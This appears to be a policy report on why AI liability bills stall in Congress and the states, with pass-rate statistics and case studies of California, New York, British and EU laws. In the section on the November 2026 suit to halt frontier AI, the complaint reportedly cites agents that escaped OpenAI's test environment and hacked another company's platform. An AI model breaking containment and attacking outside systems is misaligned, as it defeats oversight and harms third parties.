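Even without a settlement, a few test trials can take years. In August 2026, lawyers in Los Angeles were still arguing over whether to combine the second and third trials from thousands of suits against social media companies, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA*.

The complaint that courts are slow is fair, but Congress has been slower. The Raine case is 15 months old, while members of Congress have been introducing self-driving bills for nine years. A statute would not remove the delay, because courts would still have to interpret its new terms. It would help most with questions Congress can settle in a sentence, such as whether AI software counts as a product.

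### The suit to halt frontier development

On 12 November 2026, the nonprofits Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*), a restriction that no liability bill would impose.

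The groups are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices. They argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, a harm to the health or enjoyment of the public at large, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The Unfair Competition Law lets private plaintiffs sue only if they have lost money or property, and the groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat.

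The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies largely on the companies' own warnings. It cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 per cent chance that the future of AI goes very badly. It also cites agents that broke out of OpenAI's test environment in July and hacked another company's platform. The plaintiffs argue that the companies do not fully understand their systems and cannot reliably control them, and conclude that only an order to stop would protect the public.

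The plaintiffs cite a statement in Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If that is right, a lawsuit could not fully compensate the victims, and a company that could never pay the full cost would have less reason to fear being sued. That would weaken the case for leaving frontier risks to ordinary damages suits, and also the case for a strict liability statute.

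Other plaintiffs want similar orders. In September, Florida asked the judge in its case to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending in mid-November. After the filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The eight states that sued in October want to stop the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values.

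People who prefer courts to new statutes could cite these suits as evidence that existing law already applies to frontier AI. But the plaintiffs in the November suit are asking one trial judge to decide whether a whole industry may continue its main line of research. California courts have sometimes declined to apply the Unfair Competition Law when a ruling would mean setting complex economic policy, reasoning that such decisions belong to the legislature.

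## Do these bills fail more often than others, and would they pass a vote?

A liability bill may stall because too few legislators support it, or because a chair or party leader is holding it back even though most members would vote for it. Legislatures have rarely voted on these bills, so the best evidence for either explanation comes from a few votes on related AI measures. Most bills of every kind fail, so liability bills need a special explanation only if they fail more often than comparable bills. The base rate, meaning the share of all comparable bills that reach each stage, helps show whether they do.

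### How many bills become law

Members of Congress introduced 16,202 bills in 2023 and 2024. Committees reported 8.5 per cent of them, and about 1.7 per cent of all bills and joint resolutions became law. Joint resolutions also go to the president, so the last row of the table includes them with bills.

| Stage | 2023 and 2024 | January 2025 to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bills introduced | 16,202 | 15,557 |
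| Reported by a committee in the chamber where they began | 1,378 (8.5%) | 1,045 (6.7%) |
| Passed by that chamber | 935 (5.8%) | 852 (5.5%) |
| Laws, including joint resolutions | 274 (1.7%) | 103 (0.6%) |

The counts for the previous Congress come from the Congressional Record's *Final Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2024) and *Final Resume of Congressional Activity* (2026), and from the National Archives' *118th Congress*. Those for the present Congress come from the Record's *Interim Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2026) and *Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2026). The present Congress has a lower rate partly because it has not finished. In the previous Congress, 240 of the 274 laws came in the second year.

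The 1.7 per cent may itself be low by historical standards. Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024) reported that no Congress since at least the 1980s had enacted fewer laws. The share of bills passing committee looks more normal, since Time magazine once put the long-run average at 9.4 per cent.

The rate also depends on what counts as a success. Rogers (2025), writing for the bill-tracking site BillTrack50, put Congress's success rate for 2025 at 2.3 per cent, but many of those successes were ceremonial, such as commendations. The 69 laws enacted that year made up 0.6 per cent of the bills and joint resolutions introduced.

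### What the rates imply for liability bills

If each bill has a 1.655 per cent chance of becoming law, the rate for 2023 and 2024, and the bills' outcomes are independent, the chance that none of ten bills becomes law is about 85 per cent (0.98345 to the tenth power).

| Number of bills | Chance that none becomes law | Chance that no committee reports any |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85% | 41% |
| 14 | 79% | 29% |
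| 30 | 61% | 7% |
| 100 | 19% | Under 0.1% |

Since 2023 members of Congress have introduced at least 14 AI bills that would change who can sue, including the AI LEAD Act, the RISE Act, the DEFIANCE Act and Josh Hawley's bills on Section 230 and AI agents. None has become law, but 14 average bills would all fail 79 per cent of the time. Even if each had a 3 per cent chance of becoming law, all 14 would fail about 65 per cent of the time. It would take about 180 average bills for the chance of them all failing to drop below 5 per cent, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

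The bills have not done obviously worse at earlier stages either. One of the 14, the DEFIANCE Act, has passed a chamber, compared with an expected 0.8 in an average group of 14. So the failures are not evidence that companies or committee chairs have singled out AI liability, but 14 bills are too few to rule it out.

The self-driving bills did better than average at first. Of six bills introduced since 2017, counting Mike Flood's bill on vehicle standards, two left committee and one passed the House. But that count is flawed because four of the six are versions of Bob Latta's SELF DRIVE Act.

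Reintroduced copies of a bill are not independent trials, because trial lawyers or Democratic senators who reject a bill in one Congress will probably reject the same text in the next. In the extreme case, where ten copies must all pass or all fail together, the chance that none becomes law is 98 per cent, compared with 85 per cent if their outcomes were independent. Thirty bills based on ten ideas are therefore weaker evidence than the table suggests. Companion bills, which are identical texts introduced in the House and the Senate, have the same problem, and usually only one of each pair can become law.

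Counting every bill also distorts the comparison, because some bills meet little opposition. The 34 laws of 2023 include one to mint a Marine Corps anniversary coin and others to name veterans' clinics in Michigan and New Mexico. If 60 of the 274 laws and 250 of the bills had been of this kind, 1.3 per cent of the remaining bills would have become law. Leaving out bills that Congress has to pass, such as those that keep the government funded, would lower the rate further.

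Bills with no realistic chance of passing pull down the average pass rate. LegiScan's *US Congress Legislature* lists one to terminate the Department of Education and another to replace the income tax with a national sales tax. A serious liability bill should do better than those. The official figures also miss bills that succeed inside a larger package. If Congress enacts the driverless truck rules in a highway law, any separate bill with the same text will still count as a failure.

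A fairer comparison would be with other contested AI bills, and several that were not mainly about lawsuits failed too. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) lists bills that failed when Democrats last controlled the Senate, despite support from both parties. They covered deceptive AI in elections, political advertising, high-risk AI systems and personal data. Hickok and Rotenberg partly blame Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, for holding nine private forums instead of public hearings, while Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations.

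Bills that impose little on anyone did better in committee. The House Science Committee, for example, approved ten of them in one day in June 2026. This suggests that liability bills have more trouble in committee than AI research bills do, but it does not show whether the chair or the members are the obstacle.

### What predicts that a bill will leave committee

Yano, Smith and Wilkerson (2012), in *Textual Predictors of Bill Survival in Congressional Committees*, built statistical models to predict which House bills committees would approve. Adding the words of each bill to facts about its sponsor and committee improved the predictions considerably. The Monkey Cage's *Congress's Magic Words* (2012), a short account of the work, reports that once the model had a bill's words, knowing the sponsor added surprisingly little. Bills with words about spending, such as "authorize", were more likely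 to survive committee.

This fits Adler and Wilkerson's argument that a bill's subject shapes its progress. Committees regularly have to authorise spending, but a bill on who can sue an AI developer usually renews no programme, so it should do worse than the average bill whoever sponsors it. The result counts somewhat against the idea that chairs mainly help their allies, but chairs may still dislike particular subjects.

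The models predict outcomes but don't explain them. Adding the word "authorize" to the AI LEAD Act, for example, would not get it a markup. A committee may approve spending bills because most members want the money spent, because the chair does, or because the law requires a decision, and the bills' wording is not enough to tell which reason applies.

### Higher success rates in the states

State legislatures pass a larger share of their bills than Congress does, but the share varies widely by state. In 2023 and 2024, California legislators introduced about 4,800 bills and the governor signed about 1,900, or two in five. New York enacts fewer than one in ten. California limits how many bills each member can introduce, which raises the share that become law.

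The enactment rate for AI bills falls between those two states' rates. Legislators across the country introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 144, or 12 per cent, according to *2025 State of State AI Policy*, from the bill-tracking firm MultiState. MultiState counted 634 bills and 99 laws in 2024, about 16 per cent. *Five AI policy takeaways from the new Stanford HAI Index Report* gives 629 proposals and 131 laws for the same year, or 21 per cent. The counts of proposals nearly match but the counts of laws don't, so the trackers must be using different definitions.

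If each bill had a 12 per cent chance of passing, four bills would all fail about 60 per cent of the time. The four state liability bills, one of which is still pending in New Jersey, therefore show little as a group. Each state's record on other AI laws is more informative. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, lists Rhode Island as one of two states that had enacted no AI law by the end of 2025. Rhode Island's strict liability bill, S 358, failed in a legislature that had not passed even an easy AI bill. California enacted 20 AI laws in 2025, more than any other state, yet SB 813 stalled in the state Senate Appropriations Committee that year. California legislators were clearly willing to pass AI laws, so something about SB 813 or the committee's handling of it must explain its failure.

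The 12 per cent rate may still overstate a liability bill's chances of passing. Stanford HAI counts any state law whose final text includes the phrase "artificial intelligence", which takes in laws on narrow subjects such as disclosure by chatbots. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counts more than 100 new state AI laws in 2026 by 1 July. Most state legislatures have no filibuster like the US Senate's, and one party often controls the whole state government, so the theory of pivotal legislators predicts more laws there. The number of state laws is harder to reconcile with the view that AI companies can generally stop bills they dislike, unless most of the laws place little burden on them.

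### When a chamber did vote

The clearest vote on an AI measure concerned a ban on state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill, by 215 votes to 214, that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state laws regulating AI. The House moratorium would have blocked state laws imposing special civil liability on AI, such as Rhode Island's S 358, though not general tort law that treats AI like other products. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from its version. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep it.

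The tally makes opinion look more one-sided than it was. Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to pass the moratorium, voted to remove it once it was clear he would lose. Republican leaders could lose only three Republican votes on the budget bill, so a few determined opponents were probably enough to defeat the provision. Once it was bound to fail, other senators had no reason to vote for it and then have to explain that vote to their governors.

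The moratorium also shows how control over what reaches the floor can help pass a provision. A chair can use that control to hold back a popular bill, but House leaders used it to pass something that may not have had a majority of its own. House members voted on the moratorium only as part of a larger package, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterwards that she had not known it was in the bill she voted for. In the Senate, the special rules for budget bills let members force votes on amendments, so leaders could not prevent a separate vote, and senators rejected the moratorium almost unanimously.

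The Senate's vote against the moratorium supports the view that too few legislators want to take AI lawmaking away from the states, but it does not show that 99 senators want to make AI developers easier to sue. A senator who thinks tort law belongs to the states would vote against both the moratorium and the AI LEAD Act.

The DEFIANCE Act is better evidence for the view that party leaders keep bills from a vote. The Senate has twice passed this bill on sexual deepfakes without objection, but at the start of December 2026 the House had not voted on it. Republicans who normally dislike new private rights of action could have stopped the bill by objecting, so at least this one was acceptable to every senator. House Republicans may be less willing to accept the bill than their Senate colleagues, but a leader who expected it to fail could easily show that by holding a vote under suspension of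 the rules.

Unanimous consent does not show that all 100 senators support the DEFIANCE Act, since a senator who mildly dislikes it may stay silent to avoid the embarrassment of objecting to help for deepfake victims. House leaders may also have given the bill low priority without opposing it. The genetic discrimination bill also stalled in the House until control changed hands, and then passed almost unanimously. If the new Democratic House quickly passes the DEFIANCE Act with many Republican votes, it will be hard to argue that the bill had lacked support.

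Leaders mostly bring up bills they expect to pass, so the bills that reach a vote have more support than those that do not. The Senate Judiciary Committee's unanimous approval of the STOP CSAM Act and the GUARD Act probably overstates the support the AI LEAD Act would get from the same members. Even winning a vote may not be enough, since Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the safety bill SB 1047 after the California Legislature passed it.

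Legislators' public records are a rougher guide to how bills that never get a vote would fare. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reported a scorecard that rated every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster). The two parties' averages were close on safety and regulation, and far apart only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Close averages would make a bipartisan vote on AI liability more plausible, but they can hide large disagreements within each party. They are also a poor guide to how members vote on a particular bill, since every Democrat on the subcommittee voted against the SELF DRIVE Act in February.

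### What voters think

According to Pew Research Center figures cited by Hickok and Rotenberg, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in their daily lives rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in June 2026. Only 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. Both Democrats and Republicans were worried.

It is less clear that this worry decides elections. In NBC's November 2026 exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and 87 per cent called them a factor of some kind (DCD, *NBC exit poll*, 2026). But in a post-election survey by Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1 per cent (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026).

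The two results are compatible if, as seems likely, Cygnal asked voters to choose their main issue, while NBC asked them to rate a single issue it had named. Someone can call data centres a major factor and still vote mainly on the cost of living. The NBC question was also about data centres rather than AI liability. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that large majorities, including most Republicans, opposed having a data centre in their own community. Mills counted 41 local ballot contests on data centres, and the side opposing development won 40. Those voters were concerned about electricity bills and water as well as AI, and none of the contests involved the right to sue an AI developer.

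In a June 2026 survey of 1,033 registered voters by the consultancy Narrative Strategies (2026), 84 per cent had recently seen, read or heard some or a lot about AI, so lack of awareness does not explain AI's low rank in Cygnal's survey.

When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. But a crackdown could mean a new regulator, higher taxes, a ban on new data centres or easier lawsuits. At the Newsweek event where Buchanan presented the results, Nick Penniman of the reform group Issue One called for product liability rules and an agency to evaluate AI systems before release. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, also wanted more oversight of AI but didn't ask for a change in liability law. He thought existing liability law could deal with some specific harms but would be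 inadequate for existential risk.

A direct poll question about liability would have the same weakness. Suppose 70 of 100 voters agree that AI companies should pay for the harm they cause. Perhaps 30 of them mean that careless companies should pay, which is roughly present law, 25 want something like the AI LEAD Act, and 15 want strict liability for everything. Then 40 voters want more liability than the law now imposes, and only 15 would firmly support a bill modelled on Rhode Island's. The poll would still show 70 per cent support, and sponsors of very different bills could all cite it.

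Poll questions also rarely include a bill's drawbacks. A voter who supports letting people sue AI companies might change her mind if she heard that a useful chatbot could disappear, or that the bill would override her state's law. Members of Congress hear these arguments from lobbyists before they vote.

The polls fit the position-taking explanation fairly well. If voters worry about AI but mostly vote on other issues, a senator can respond to the worry by announcing a bill, and few voters will check whether it passed. Given the polls, members also have little reason to fear that voters would punish them for supporting tighter rules on AI companies, which weakens one version of the view that too few legislators want the change.

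### What evidence would settle the matter

Comparing failure rates will not show which explanation is right any time soon. If liability bills left committee half as often as other bills, at 4.25 per cent instead of 8.5 per cent, a researcher would need about 500 liability bills and 500 comparable other bills to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Congress has produced a few dozen AI liability bills at most, and some of those are copies.

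Researchers could learn more from a smaller set of close matches, pairing each liability bill with another AI bill from the same Congress and committee that had a similar number of cosponsors from each party. If the liability bills still got fewer markups, their subject would be the likely obstacle. The records of lobbyists' positions that Kistner and Shor used for Colorado, Montana and Nebraska could then show whether the gap was widest for bills that companies opposed.

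A recorded vote on one of the stalled bills would be even more useful, as would party whips' private counts of how members intend to vote. The change of control in January will partly test whether committee chairs or a lack of votes stalled the bills, because new chairs will take over the same committees. If the new Senate Judiciary chair schedules a markup of the AI LEAD Act and the bill passes easily, the old chair was probably the obstacle. If the new chair also leaves it alone, a lack of votes becomes more likely. The election also changed the membership, so the test would need to look separately at members who served in both Congresses.

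## What the laws that did pass have in common

Some legislatures have passed laws much like the bills that keep stalling elsewhere. California enacted two AI liability laws in 2025, Britain settled who pays for self-driving crashes in 2018, and the European Union has extended strict product liability to software. Congress has passed liability shields for aircraft makers, gun companies and vaccine manufacturers. Any features that these laws share and the failed bills lack might help explain which bills pass.

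### California's two liability laws of 2025

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, which covers companion chatbots, on 13 October 2025. These are AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators to have a protocol for preventing their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, for example by referring users who mention suicide to a crisis line. Operators must tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could think otherwise. Every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break.

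Anyone injured because an operator broke these rules can sue for an injunction, legal costs, and the greater of actual losses and $1,000 per violation. SB 243 does not impose strict liability for harm, so an operator that followed every rule would have a defence to a claim under it even if a user died, though the family could still sue under ordinary tort law.

The Assembly passed the final bill by 59 votes to 1 and the Senate by 33 to 3, according to GovBuddy's *Senate Bill No. 243*. An earlier version, described in a California Legislature analysis, required independent audits, which legislators dropped while keeping the right to sue. The bill doesn't cover customer service bots, video game characters that discuss only the game, or simple voice assistants, so many businesses that use chatbots had little reason to fight it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot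 Legislation* noted that the right to sue had still drawn attention because it could lead to large damages claims.

The other law, AB 316, removes a single defence. California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In a case like Jenifer Hanki's, a robotaxi company could not blame its software for stopping in a bad place, but it could still blame the passenger who opened the door. The claimant would still have to prove carelessness or a defect.

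AB 316 passed the Assembly 78 to 0 and the Senate 38 to 0, according to PolicyRisk's *California AB 316*. Shortly before those votes, senators amended the bill to clarify which defences and evidence it did not affect (California Legislature, 2025). The law firm Baker Botts called the ban "narrow but targeted". Courts might have rejected the banned defence anyway, in which case the law changed little for companies.

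### SB 1047 and the veto of 2024

SB 1047, by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, would have imposed much heavier duties on developers of models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. They would have had to take reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risks of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They would also have needed a way to shut a model down and an outside audit every year.

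The final text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), let the state attorney general sue but gave injured people no new right to sue. If a violation caused death, injury or loss of property, or put the public in imminent danger, the developer could owe a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30 per cent for later violations. For a model trained with $500 million of computing power, the limits would be $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for later ones.

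The bill would have done more than require paperwork, even though it created no private right of action. The attorney general could have sought damages, including punitive damages. The bill would have voided contract terms that waived a developer's liability or shifted it to customers. If a group of companies had structured itself to escape liability unreasonably, a court could have held its members jointly liable.

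An earlier, stricter version would have created a Frontier Model Division, a new state office to review developers' annual certifications and advise the attorney general on violations, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. On 15 August 2024 the Assembly Appropriations Committee approved the bill 11 to 3, with amendments that removed the division and gave its main tasks to an existing agency.

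Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists the other changes. Developers would face civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, and would no longer have to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. They would have to take "reasonable care" rather than give "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe, which brought the duty close to ordinary negligence law. Some amendments made the bill stricter, such as one requiring developers to publish their safety protocols. Calvin worked for a group that supported the bill, but MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* also reported that the amendments removed the division and narrowed the grounds for lawsuits.

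The Assembly passed the amended SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to the changes by 30 to 9 the next day, according to FastDemocracy. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Gatekeeping cannot explain the bill's failure, because committee members weakened it instead of holding it, and both houses passed it.

The theory of pivotal legislators fits better. Overriding a veto in California takes two-thirds of each house, or 54 Assembly members and 27 senators. SB 1047 had enough votes in the Senate but was six short in the Assembly, although some members who did not vote might have supported an override. Vetoes are fairly common there, but overrides are rare. CalMatters (2024) reported that Newsom vetoed nearly 16 per cent of the roughly 1,200 bills legislators passed that year.

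It is less clear that the bill's penalties caused the veto. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) does not mention them. Newsom objected that the bill singled out expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a company used its model in a high-risk setting. He also wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". CalChamber (2024), a business group, thanked him for the veto and made the broader complaint that the bill would have stifled innovation. Newsom may have had other reasons that he left out, but his veto message is poor evidence that he rejected liability itself.

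### SB 53, the version that passed

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had recruited experts to help the state develop its approach to AI (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). Their working group published recommendations in June 2025, and Wiener based much of his next bill, SB 53, on them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor".

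SB 53 is mainly a transparency law. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law does not impose a general duty of reasonable care or ban the release of a dangerous model.

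The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For a company at the revenue threshold, that cap is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. The law does let employees who report serious dangers sue if their employer retaliates. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

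The laws that passed give injured people no new claims but leave their existing ones in place. SB 53 might help in a negligence case, because a claimant could cite the developer's failure to follow its published safety plan.

The bill shrank further in the legislature. The committee's analysis shows that Wiener dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million. The AI developer Anthropic supported the bill. Two industry groups opposed it outright, and three others, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless Wiener made more changes.

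Senators voted 37 to 0 for SB 53 in May 2025, before Wiener added the transparency rules. The Assembly passed it on 12 September with 59 votes, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models*. Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

The change in liability is only one possible reason for the different outcome. SB 53 also followed recommendations that Newsom had commissioned, created no new regulatory board, and had the support of a leading developer.

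### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor also weakened a frontier AI bill, but by negotiating changes to it. The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). The attorney general could have sought up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The bill expressly ruled out a private right of action.

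Governor Kathy Hochul thought New York's RAISE Act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) described her proposed changes as a complete rewrite and reported that the two sides at first seemed deadlocked. They settled on fines of $1 million and $3 million, although Hochul had reportedly wanted a flat $1 million (Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025)).

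Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, a week after President Trump issued an order intended to override state AI laws (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). She signed on the understanding that legislators would replace its text, and she signed the replacement in March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The replacement (New York State Senate, 2026) copies much of SB 53 and drops the ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk. It goes further than SB 53 in some respects. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours rather than 15 days. Large developers must also register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can write further rules, and pay for its work. But the law gives injured people no right to sue.

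### Britain and the European Union

Britain dealt with crashes first, in the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which makes the insurer pay when an insured self-driving car causes an accident while driving itself. The victim has to prove that the vehicle caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer, so the difficult dispute over the software is between two companies. The insurer must also compensate the person who would otherwise have been driving if they are injured.

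The rule leaves some questions open. If a passenger opens a door into a cyclist's path, as Hanki alleges happened, an insurer could argue that the passenger caused the accident rather than the car. The Act also applies only to vehicles the government has listed as able to drive themselves. No car qualified when Parliament passed the Act, so neither insurers nor manufacturers were giving up existing income.

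The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 added a safety and licensing system on top of the insurance rule. Each authorised vehicle must have a company responsible for how it drives, and the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for driving offences while the system is in control. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in 2027.

British ministers also have much more control over the legislative timetable than US party leaders. Government business takes priority on most days in the House of Commons, and most government bills pass. The insurance rule first appeared in a bill that lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the 2017 election. Ministers reintroduced it that autumn, and it became law the following July even though the government no longer had a majority of its own. In the US, the sponsor would have needed a committee chair to take up the bill again.

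The European Union's new Product Liability Directive is broader. It replaces a 1985 law that already made producers strictly liable for defective products, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. The main exception is free and open-source software supplied non-commercially. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes either one too hard to prove. The European Parliament approved the directive in March 2024 by 543 votes to 6, with 57 abstentions.

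Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and the new rules cover products that companies put on the market after that date. Governments often miss such deadlines, but the directive binds them even if they do.

The Commission proposed this directive on the same day as the AI Liability Directive, which it later withdrew. Both were meant to help injured people, but the one that passed updated rules that every member state already had, while the other would have created common rules on fault, which national law mostly governs.

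### Liability shields in Congress

Congress has passed several laws that protect particular industries from lawsuits, which might suggest it is more willing to narrow the right to sue than to widen it.

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 bars most lawsuits against the makers of small aircraft once the aircraft is 18 years old. Output had fallen from about 18,000 aircraft in 1978 to fewer than 1,000 by the early 1990s, and manufacturers blamed the cost of lawsuits over old planes. The law kept some claims alive, including those by people on the ground and those against makers that had misled safety regulators. A Democratic Congress passed the law, and President Clinton signed it.

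The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005, passed after cities began suing the gun industry in the late 1990s, shields gun makers and dealers from most lawsuits over crimes that other people commit with their products. It still allows suits over defective guns and against sellers who knowingly break gun laws, but it gives nothing in return to people who lost the right to sue.

The passage of the gun industry's liability shield supports the idea that sponsors sometimes prefer current law to an amended bill. In 2004 senators attached a renewal of the federal assault weapons ban and a background check requirement for gun shows. The shield's supporters then turned against the bill, and the Senate rejected it 90 to 8. In 2005, with four more Republicans in the Senate, it passed 65 to 31 without those additions.

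Vaccine makers received liability protection in exchange for a compensation programme. In the 1980s parents sued over injuries they attributed to the whooping cough vaccine, and some manufacturers stopped making it. Under the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, an injured person must claim from a federal programme, which pays without proof of fault, before suing. The payments come from a 75-cent tax on each dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. Congress passed the law as part of a larger health package, and President Reagan signed it despite his doubts about the programme.

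These three shields do not prove that Congress prefers to protect companies, because broader attempts to do so have done badly. In 1996 Clinton vetoed a bill that would have limited damages in all kinds of product liability cases, and repeated attempts to cap medical malpractice damages have failed. Burbank and Farhang collected bills meant to discourage lawsuits, and most of those failed too.

Congress has also passed narrow laws that widen the right to sue. One, in 2022, lets people who allege sexual assault or harassment take their cases to court even if they signed an arbitration agreement. The House passed it by 335 to 97 and the Senate by voice vote. The sponsors of the self-driving bills could not agree on a similar exception for crash victims. Both kinds of liability law seem able to pass when they cover a limited group.

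### Which features the laws share

The table compares nine of these laws on six features that might have helped them pass. "Narrow" means the law covers one kind of product or changes one rule. The last column shows what the law did to injured people's own right to sue.

| Law | Narrow | Identifiable victims | Executive shaped the bill | Compensates those who lose | Part of a larger package | Private lawsuits |
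|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 (California, 2025) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | New right |
| AB 316 (California, 2025) | Yes | No | No | No | No | Removes one defence |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Whistleblowers only |
| RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No new right |
| Insurer-pays rule (Britain, 2018) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | New right |
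| Product Liability Directive (EU, 2024) | No | No | Yes | No | No | Widened |
| Aircraft shield (US, 1994) | Yes | No | No | No | No | Restricted |
| Gun shield (US, 2005) | Yes | No | No | No | No | Restricted |
| Vaccine programme (US, 1986) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Restricted |

No feature appears in all nine laws. Narrow scope comes closest, and the veto of another California bill suggests that it helps. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless they could meet a demanding safety test. He was concerned that the bill could amount to banning minors from using the chatbots. But the RISE Act is also narrow, and it has not left committee.

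SB 53 and the RAISE Act both passed without a private right of action, which suggests that leaving one out may make a bill easier to pass. But SB 1047 also had none and did not become law, while SB 243 created one and passed almost unanimously. Private lawsuits may be less of an obstacle when the likely claimants are children and the law applies to few companies, though one bill can't establish that.

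Sympathetic victims help explain why SB 243 and the vaccine programme passed. Parents have also testified in support of the AI LEAD Act, but it has stalled. The gun shield passed even though it kept some shooting victims out of court.

Executive support matters most where the executive controls the agenda. Britain's ministers could put their bill back on the timetable. The European Commission has even more control over what legislators consider, but it still gave up on the AI Liability Directive. In the states, a governor's power comes mainly from the veto. Newsom and Hochul used it to shape the final text, but Ron DeSantis could not get his AI bills through the Florida House, which his own party controlled.

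Compensation can make a deal possible by giving opponents something in return. Vaccine makers got protection from lawsuits, and families got a fund that pays without proof of fault. British insurers took on a new liability but can recover the money from manufacturers. Transparency requirements, which the RISE Act and Illinois's SB 3444 offered in exchange for a shield, do less for an injured person because they provide no money. But the gun and aircraft shields passed without a compensation fund, so compensation is not necessary either.

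Attaching a provision to a larger package helped the vaccine programme and Section 230, which Congress passed within the Telecommunications Act of 1996. The same tactic failed for the AV START Act in 2018 and for the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. All four state AI laws in the table passed as standalone bills.

Studying only the laws that passed is also a weak way to explain why they passed, because failed bills may have the same features. Suppose 10 of 100 liability bills pass, and 9 of those 10 are narrow. Whether narrow bills are more likely to pass depends on how many of the 90 failures are also narrow. If 60 are, 13 per cent of narrow bills pass, compared with 3 per cent of broad ones. If 80 are, the rates are about 10 and 9 per cent, and narrowness makes almost no difference.

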